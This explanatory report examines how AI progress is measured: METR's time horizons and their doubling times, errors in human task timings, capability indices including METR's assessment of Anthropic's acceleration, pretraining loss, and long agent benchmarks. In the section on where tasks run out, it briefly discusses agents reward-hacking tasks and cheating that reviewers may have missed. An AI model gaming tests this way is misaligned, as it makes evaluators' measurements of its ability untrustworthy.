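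The fitted curve rose fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Errors in the human times probably don't fully explain the flat stretch, because they would tend to flatten the curve everywhere. However, Nguyen and Fithian took those times as given and did not test this.

To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both of their models scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. There was little difference for the strongest systems.

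A tenfold gain in the horizon therefore represents less progress when it crosses the flat stretch. For example, a system with a 15-minute horizon may be only very slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon, because their chances of success are similar at every task length. Horizons may have grown rapidly around the GPT-4 era partly because models could cross the flat stretch with little improvement.

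The overall trend holds up despite this criticism. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time. After they rescaled the abilities to fit the same axis, the result was almost identical to METR's chart (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's fit uses every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on its ability estimates. The times on the axis are less certain than the shape of the trend. A point at 10 minutes may place a model correctly relative to other models but still give the wrong length for the tasks it can do half the time.

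Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising evenly for tasks that take people several days. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve could become flat or steep there. If it became steep, the chart could show a slowdown even though agents were still improving at the same rate. If it became flat, a real slowdown could go unnoticed. A new set of longer tasks would need the same check before it could be used to measure a change of pace.

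### How good are the human times?

A time horizon is measured in human completion time, which is known only roughly. Barry estimated the error by comparing different people's attempts at the same task. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true time. Researchers' estimates were somewhat worse, with 80% within a factor of four. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, an expert estimated the time for 29% of the tasks because METR had no valid human measurement. Such estimates are far more common among long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

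Leaving out failed attempts makes the recorded times too short. Suppose three people try a task, one finishes in two hours, and the other two give up after five. METR records two hours, although the failures suggest that the task usually takes longer. ErnestScribbler, in a reanalysis published on November 29, 2026, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Thomas Kwa, in a note on the measure's limitations for METR (2026), defends the omission, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, such as misreading an instruction. The right correction is therefore probably smaller than 28 to 47%.

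Random error, by contrast, tends to inflate the horizons of the best models. In any noisy set of measurements, the highest values are more likely to be too high than too low, so many of the longest tasks probably take less time than recorded. Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the data, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. He roughly estimated that correcting for the noise could lower the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though he couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. A cruder check, capping task times at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

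The two corrections, a rise of 28 to 47% and a fall of 30%, almost cancel out when multiplied together. This calculation is crude, and the corrections may overlap, but it suggests that these corrections alone don't make METR's figures clearly too high or too low.

The trend is more robust. When ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks, the doubling times barely changed, and even the horizons' confidence intervals widened by only 14%.

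METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time. If so, the times recorded for people on hard tasks are too short compared with those on easy ones. The newest models' horizons depend on the hard tasks, so these models would look less capable than they are, and progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

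Kwa and colleagues found this kind of uneven error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's time estimates for its easiest tasks were especially low compared with how long METR's contractors took. This lowered the horizons of weaker models most and probably helped make growth look faster. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period.

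The level of the horizon depends even more on whose work is timed. Kwa and colleagues took a small number of real changes to METR's own software and compared contractors with the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer, because they had to learn how the code worked before they could change it. The agents succeeded as often as their horizons predicted from the contractors' times, but less often than predicted from the maintainers' times. On that evidence, a two-hour horizon corresponds to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the project. That range is a better starting point than two hours for a company estimating how much of an experienced employee's day an agent could take over.

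### Tidy tasks and messy work

Even perfect timings would not answer the objection that METR's tasks are unlike real work. *Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin (Transformer, January 2026), lists this complaint first. Witkin accepts that METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are far shorter, but thinks readers are likely to overinterpret those too.

METR agrees with much of this description. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear goals, and are scored by a program. Kwa's note lists ways the tasks differ from the real world, including that they are clearly defined and lack context and "messiness". Agents performed substantially worse when METR's staff judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The disagreement is about whether unrealistic tasks also give the wrong rate of improvement.

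Kwa and colleagues (2025) tested, as far as their tasks allowed, whether agents do worse on messier work. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that tend to make real work harder, such as novelty, limited resources, and an environment that changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. In the transcripts, agents also struggled when they received no clear feedback or had to look for information that nobody had pointed them to.

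But performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau in the messier group. This is the paper's best evidence that tidiness affects how well agents perform more than how fast they improve. The evidence is limited because even the messier tasks could be scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues say that progress could be meaningfully slower on the full range of tasks in a software engineer's job.

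*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, reports that one of the paper's authors has since argued that its central findings withstand the criticism. Defenders of the chart also point to similar trends on other benchmarks. Witkin answered in Transformer that those benchmarks share the same faults: people guessed many of the human completion times, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI developers train their models heavily for all of them. If he is right, agreement between the benchmarks adds little support for the trend, since the same errors would produce the same trend in each. His point about training also weakens the comparison of messy and tidy tasks, because training on work that a program can check could raise scores on both groups without a similar gain on work that no program can check.

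## How fast the time horizon has grown

In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Its 2026 estimate for the whole period since 2019 is almost the same, but its estimates for models released since 2023 or 2024 range from about three to four and a half months. Some of that difference is faster progress, but some comes from new tasks and the choice of starting year.

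### Fitting a doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the frontier models, meaning those that had the longest horizon when they came out. With base-2 logarithms, each unit on the vertical axis is one doubling, so the slope of the line is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time in days is one divided by the slope.

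Two models are enough to show the arithmetic:

doubling time = days between releases ÷ log2(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, which is 180 times as long, or 7.5 doublings. The releases were 1,059 days apart, so the horizon doubled every 141 days on average. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Opus 4.6's 95% interval.

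| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Multiple of GPT-4's | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 80 | 6.3 | 168 days |
| 12 hours | 180 | 7.5 | 141 days |
| 66 hours | 990 | 10 | 106 days |

The longest of these horizons is more than 12 times the shortest, but the doubling times differ by a factor of only 1.6, because the error is spread over almost three years.

Over a few months, the same error can hide the trend. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which, as Cotra notes, had a horizon of about five hours. That pair gives a doubling time of two months. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, released three and a half months apart with horizons of 214 and 320 minutes, give about six months. These two figures don't show that growth became three times faster. A line through many models is steadier, but the newest model still influences it strongly because it sits at the end, and that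 model usually has the widest interval.

The method also assumes that growth is exponential. METR compared three curves for the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth levelling off, and without such a sign, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Most of the fastest growth came after March 2025, so the comparison can't rule out that the trend has since become steeper than exponential.

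### From seven months to four

The first revised estimates came from testing new models on the same tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt took this to mean that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by then if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on the tasks METR used at the time.

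In January 2026 METR replaced the tasks. METR published estimates from both sets, with 95% intervals for some of them.

| Models released | TH1.0 (days) | TH1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though six and a half is closer. The differences between the rows are larger than they may look, since a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while 131 days multiplies it by about 7 and 89 days by about 17.

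The first row did not change when METR changed the tasks, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models. Retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required a substantially different scaffold, so METR combined their old horizons with the new ones for later models. The long trend therefore includes results from two different sets of tasks.

In the second row, the doubling time fell by a fifth, so the number of doublings per year rose by about a quarter. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. About four-fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4, whose horizon fell from 5.4 minutes on the old tasks to 3.5 on the new ones. The rest comes from Opus 4.5, whose horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320. METR's new testing software can't explain GPT-4's drop, because METR used the old software to run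 GPT-4 on the new tasks.

METR points out that the new estimate of 131 days lies within the old interval of 129 to 211, but says this is less reassuring than it sounds because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, 53 of them with a revised definition or human time, and added 73, so the two results should be closer together than the interval suggests.

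The doubling time seems to depend more on the choice of tasks than on the accuracy of the human timings. The revised set of tasks changed it by 34 days, while ErnestScribbler's changes to the timings changed it by less than 10%, which is at most about 13 days for an estimate of 131 days.

The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a smaller effect. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Even if Opus 4.6 lost the full 20%, which would put its uncorrected horizon at 15 hours, the correction lengthened the doubling time in the worked example by only five days, from 136 to 141.

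METR added its last TH1.1 result, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. Its page then listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time-horizon estimate. METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Some gaps on the chart exist because METR had limited time to run evaluations.

The next estimate came on November 20, 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues presented METR's new set of longer tasks, TH2. Faisal's summary of the press coverage gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days. That falls between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it supports the faster trend but isn't evidence of further acceleration. Newsroom America also reports continued exponential growth on tasks a program can check. It gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months,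 but METR first published seven months, and four matches its later estimate for models since 2023.

Recent models can reportedly complete tasks that would take a person a working week, which also favours the faster rate. Growing from 12 hours in February 2026 to 40 hours would take the time horizon about 1.7 doublings. The best models would reach 40 hours in August 2026 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in January 2027 at the old rate of 196 days. This rough check is only weak evidence, because the top of Opus 4.6's interval was already well above 40 hours in February.

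### Did growth speed up around 2024?

Kwa and colleagues noted in their original paper that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six models supported the estimate. One way to test whether the growth rate changed is to compare a single line through all the models with two lines that meet at a break. The two lines always fit at least as well because they can bend at the break, so the improvement in fit has to be larger than chance would produce. With few models, chance alone can produce a large improvement.

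The old tasks gave only weak evidence that growth had sped up since 2023. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 (129 to 211 days) overlapped heavily with the interval for the whole period (162 to 223 days). On TH1.1, the interval since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the old interval for the whole period. The difference between recent and earlier models is larger than this comparison shows, because the whole period includes the recent models, which shorten its doubling time. METR also found that a single line fit the data slightly less well with the new tasks than with the old, as one would expect if the trend bends.

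But TH1.1 has only 11 frontier models, all from 2023 or later. The slope before 2023 depends on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose horizons were measured on the old tasks. GPT-4's measured horizon fell by a third or more when the tasks changed. If GPT-3.5's would have fallen as much, the joined trend is too high before 2023, which would affect both the early slope and the size of the apparent break.

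Splitting the period at a few well-known models gives a better idea of its shape. The table uses TH1.1 horizons except for GPT-2.

| From | To | Growth | Days | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019), 2 seconds | GPT-4 (March 2023), 3.5 minutes | 105-fold | 1,489 | 222 |
| GPT-4, 3.5 minutes | GPT-4o (May 2024), 5 minutes | 1.4-fold | 426 | 828 |
| GPT-4o, 5 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 1 hour | 12-fold | 287 | 80 |
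| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), 12 hours | 12-fold | 346 | 97 |

The time horizon hardly grew in the 14 months after GPT-4. It then grew 12-fold in about nine months and 12-fold again in about eleven. A trend line that starts in 2024 begins near the end of the slow period, so its doubling time of 89 days may partly reflect catch-up growth. A line that starts with GPT-4 includes the slow period and gives a doubling time of 141 days. Both starting points are valid, but quoting only the 89 days means choosing the one that shows the fastest growth.

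The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may also exaggerate the jump from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because much of the rise from 5 minutes to an hour falls within it.

The rise from one hour to 12 does not, and it still took only 97 days per doubling. Opus 4.6's interval gives a range of 57 to 144 days, ignoring the uncertainty in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. Even 144 days is well below 196. This is probably the best evidence in METR's data that growth has been faster since early 2025 than over the long run, although it comes from a single year and depends heavily on one model.

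Other benchmarks give partial support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming in which models have no external tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on work without tools, so models may really have improved more slowly there. Epoch AI also had too little data to reliably detect a change in the rate of progress, with only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

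*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts results on the same family of tasks into horizons, using a language model's estimates of how long each task would take a person. Across ten models, each the best to date, from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months on average, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. METR's figures for nearly the same span give a similar doubling time of 141 days, or 4.6 months. The horizons themselves differ more, with Opus 4.6 at 38 hours on WeirdML and 12 hours on METR's tasks.

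The two benchmarks also differ on when growth was fastest. On WeirdML, the horizon rose from 24 minutes to 6.2 hours by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It doubled every 3.8 months over that period, then slowed to one doubling every 6.5 months from o1-preview to Opus 4.6. METR's horizons grew fastest in the later period. The intervals for individual models on WeirdML are wide, and o1-preview may just have been unusually strong on these tasks. Still, a general acceleration in programming ability should have shown up on both benchmarks. The evidence fits better with a speed-up in work that uses tools and that developers train for, though its size is uncertain.

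### Where the tasks run out

An agent's time horizon is well measured only if the agent fails a fair number of tasks longer than that horizon. By early 2026, few such tasks were left. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

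With so few failures on the longest tasks, the fitted curve can cross 50% almost anywhere. The longer tasks in TH1.1 had reduced this problem for Opus 4.5, cutting the upper end of METR's interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon. The problem returned with the next Opus model, Opus 4.6, for which the ratio was 5.5. The upper end for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice as long as the longest task in the set, so it depends more on the assumed curve than on anything the agent did. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

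METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.0, but on only 5 of the 31 in TH1.1. Adding long tasks therefore reduced the error from having too few of them, but made the results depend more on guesses about how long those tasks take people.

Recorded passes can also be wrong. METR's January revision changed or removed some tasks because they were easy to reward-hack, had confusing descriptions or contained scoring errors. If METR's reviewers still missed some cheating, and one in ten recorded passes near an agent's horizon was illegitimate, its true success rate there would be 45% instead of 50%. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example of METR's curve, the agent's true horizon would be about a fifth shorter.

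If this affected all models equally, the doubling time would stay the same. If it affected only Opus 4.6, the doubling time in the worked example would rise from 141 days to 148. That is a minor correction over three years, but the same effect would matter much more when comparing two models released a few months apart.

TH2 extends the range to longer tasks. In February 2026, METR wrote that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less and that it would have to build longer ones. According to Newsroom America, the November update added tasks with far longer estimated human times, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which test judgement. The old set lacked tasks that the strongest agents would fail, and the longer tasks fill that gap.

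But most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, which could distort the newest part of the trend. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out, but a consistent tendency to overestimate long projects would not. If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true times, the horizons of the newest models would also be about twice too long, while those of older models, which depend on shorter tasks, would hardly change. At 110 days per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.3 times a year. Without the one false doubling, it would double 2.3 times, or once every 157 days. Over the past year alone, an error of that size would therefore make a rate close to the old one look like an acceleration. Underestimating the longest tasks by the same factor could hide real growth.

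Better timings may not be enough for still longer tasks, because human time may stop being a good measure of difficulty. Cotra observes that several people could hardly share a one-hour debugging job, but could divide an eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, somewhat more easily. Splitting up a month-long project is quite feasible and may even help. She thinks that few software projects are year-long tasks in the way that fixing a simple bug is a one-hour task, and that most look more like bundles of jobs that take a few weeks each.

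If that were entirely true, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Its measured horizon might then rise sharply after a fairly small gain in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that workers can do without seeing the whole might itself be a two-month task. She reports a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty instead by the calendar time a large team would need.

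## Indices built from many benchmarks, and training loss

A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. It needs no human timings, so it avoids the guesswork in METR's longest tasks, and it can include models that METR never tested. Pretraining loss doesn't need tasks, because it measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its developer trains it to follow instructions or use tools. Both kinds of measure show periods of faster progress, but they differ on when those periods began and how much progress sped up.

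### How an index links separate tests

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI. Few benchmarks suit both old and new models, because old models score near zero on new tests and new models score near 100% on old ones. ECI gets around this with item-response theory, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Epoch AI gives the usual formula in describing a related index of mathematics tests:

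expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model's expected score follows an S-curve as its ability rises, and the slope sets how steep the curve is. The log-odds of the expected score equal slope × (ability − difficulty), which is a straight line in ability.

In an invented example, an old model and a new one have scores on different benchmarks, and a third model has scores on both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

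| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not run | −1 |
| Shared | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not run | 73% | 4 |

On the easy benchmark, the old model's 27% corresponds to log-odds of −1 and the shared model's 88% to log-odds of 2, so their abilities are −1 and 2. The shared model scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which places its ability 1 below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which places its ability 1 above the difficulty, at 4. The new model is therefore 5 units above the old one.

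The result depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and the new model's ability would be 3, so the gain from the shared model to the new one would be half as large. One shared model isn't enough to estimate the slope, so an index needs several models that have been tested on both benchmarks. This requirement is hardest to meet when measuring recent pace, because ability estimates for the newest models depend on the newest benchmarks, which have been run on the fewest models.

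The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out about 14 months apart, so 20 points is about 14 months of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that ECI can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human time, but that its scores are harder to interpret than time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, while an ECI score of 150 only places a model relative to others. A one-point gain also doesn't necessarily mean the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, a problem that Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, finds in every measure of AI ability.

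Some forecasters convert ECI scores into time horizons to restore the units. The converted horizons can be much longer than those companies see in their own work. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), at 80% success they are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap may depend on which workers' time is measured. In METR's small comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to make the same changes. If the companies' figures assume staff who know the code, that difference could explain much of the gap, but a factor of about two to eight would remain. The converted horizons may also be too long because the conversion extends a relationship beyond the range where METR could measure it well.

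### What the indices show about pace

Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores have risen faster since about April 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts the new rate at roughly twice the old one.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the speed-up by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data and checking how well each predicted the next six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion also held in a version of the data designed to stop more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Several curves that bend steadily upward also predicted well, so the data support an acceleration but don't show exactly how large it was or whether the rate is still rising.

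METR has its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix to their November 2026 update. Like ECI, MCI lets models vary how much text they produce while working on a task. Neither index shows a further break in early 2026, according to a METR research note summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The main evidence for a recent acceleration comes from inside one company.

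### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic keeps its own version of ECI, known as AECI, which includes models it hasn't released. METR used AECI in the assessment of Anthropic that it published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

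METR's overall estimate, based on all the evidence it saw, is about twice the rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Calculations from the index alone gave varying results.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
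| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models progressed almost as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate. The earlier period starts at about the time of ECI's break in April 2024, so METR was comparing recent progress with a rate that was already fast by historical standards. But METR considered that the earlier rate might have been unusually slow for other reasons, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

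The lower figure for all developers could have two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, which would make its recent gains look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the Anthropic-only figure may be the better guide to its progress. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

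METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this share substantially uncertain. If the rate doubled and the causes add up, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors besides AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life". AI's share matters for forecasts because better models could speed up research further, while a one-off improvement in staffing or methods could not.

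Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports two possible pressures on METR's independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

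Anthropic's private figures were close to METR's. In August, the company had publicly estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement between METR and Anthropic only modestly supports the estimate, because both worked from Anthropic's data.

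### A jump or a steeper trend

Much of the apparent acceleration could come from one unusually good model. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and a much larger model adds a one-off 5 points. The index gains 20 points that year, a third more than usual, then goes back to gaining 15 a year. A straight line extended from the fast year would overestimate later gains.

Anthropic's Mythos models, which belong to a larger class than its Opus models, could have caused such a jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate. The unreleased models in METR's chart don't fit that pattern. Adding the latest internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

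In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart to test a combination of the two, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the points quite well. Because new models may take time to affect research, dprkay also tried changing the slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave a slope ratio of 1.69. Both figures fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Over two years, a rate of 1.63 would produce about 3.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, compared with 3.8 years at 1.9. The disagreement therefore has little effect on short-term forecasts, but it affects what to conclude from the year that contained the jump.

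It is easy to read too much into the redrawn charts, as dprkay acknowledges. The error bars are large, the choice of models affects the trend, and new benchmarks appear in response to new models, which may push an index towards a straight line. Opus models alone improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points on the Mythos line. At that rate they would soon overtake the larger models, and some of their catching up may come from learning from Mythos's outputs. dprkay concludes that the rate of improvement has probably reached about twice the old rate, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

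Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, since the two companies' indices are separate measures and one company can speed up while another doesn't. But DeepMind's steady rate and the lower figure for all developers, 1.4, are both reasons not to treat Anthropic's rate as the pace of the whole field.

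### A measure without tasks

Pretraining is the stage in which a base model learns to predict a very large body of text, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. To measure the loss, a tester gives the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 90%, their losses would be 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, for an average of 0.34. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, here 1.4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.4 equally likely tokens each time. Loss is therefore also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

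Measuring loss requires no graders or human timings, and a developer can do it before teaching the model to use tools. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. He argues that most other training methods make use of intelligence that the model gains by learning to predict text. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI supported the proposal by publishing the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase.

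Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to this record for METR, with a break in February 2026 and OpenAI's internal model left out. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. It fell more in the nine months after the break (about 0.12) than in the three to four years before it (less than 0.1).

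The change is large, but the multiple isn't well determined. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give about four to ten times. Because the earlier rate was so close to zero, small differences in it change the multiple a lot. If loss had fallen by 0.035 a year before 2026 instead of 0.022, the same recent rate would be only 4.5 times as fast.

Changes in how models split text into tokens could also distort the record. Longer tokens mean fewer and possibly harder predictions for the same text, so averages per token aren't comparable without a correction. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. That change came well before 2026, so it would mainly affect the earlier slope. OpenAI also concedes that its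 set of test code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed the constant-failure model of time horizons, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

Even if the bend is real, OpenAI may have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a model codenamed Spud brought together two years of research. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart. OpenAI could then have applied its accumulated improvements and used computing power it had not previously put into pretraining, which would produce a fast fall even if research had not sped up. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim that it is certain.

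Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. The company published its loss curve on December 4, and METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The two companies used different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, and only roughly.

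### When loss and ability diverge

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objects to using loss as the main measure of capability. He wrote on December 4 that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capabilities, including ECI scores, while hardly changing the loss.

The blog Don't Worry About the Vase points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. During that period, METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase. Anyone who relied on pretraining loss would have concluded that OpenAI's progress had nearly stalled, when its agents were improving quickly.

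The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but ECI and MCI did not speed up to match. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens, for example when working through a problem in text. Better use of those tokens can raise benchmark scores even if the base model's loss barely changes. The balance between lower loss and better token use has shifted across OpenAI's models, which could explain why loss and benchmark scores don't speed up together.

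This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports. If it is right, the indices kept rising while pretraining barely improved because models made better use of output tokens, and faster pretraining progress has since replaced some of that contribution. An index could therefore rise steadily even while the sources of the gains change substantially.

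## Whole programs written by agents

Agents have written or rewritten whole programs, some with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. These programs are more direct evidence of ability than a fitted curve or an index, because people can run them. Benchmarks with project-length tasks show how often agents succeed on their own. Companies' accounts of rewriting their own software show what agents can do under an engineer's supervision, but few exist, and companies choose which to publish.

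### SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours each. In eight tasks, the agent writes a new version of existing software. One of these involves porting Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, from the language Go to Rust. In another five, the agent builds a working copy of a product such as Slack or Excel. The other seven involve machine learning or optimisation.

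The instructions specify the result but not the method. Most tasks come with some tests that the agent can run, but stricter hidden tests decide the score. An agent that writes a C compiler, for example, has to match an established compiler on 896 tests. For four of the product copies, a second AI agent also tries out the finished program as a user would, because an interface is hard to evaluate with a script.

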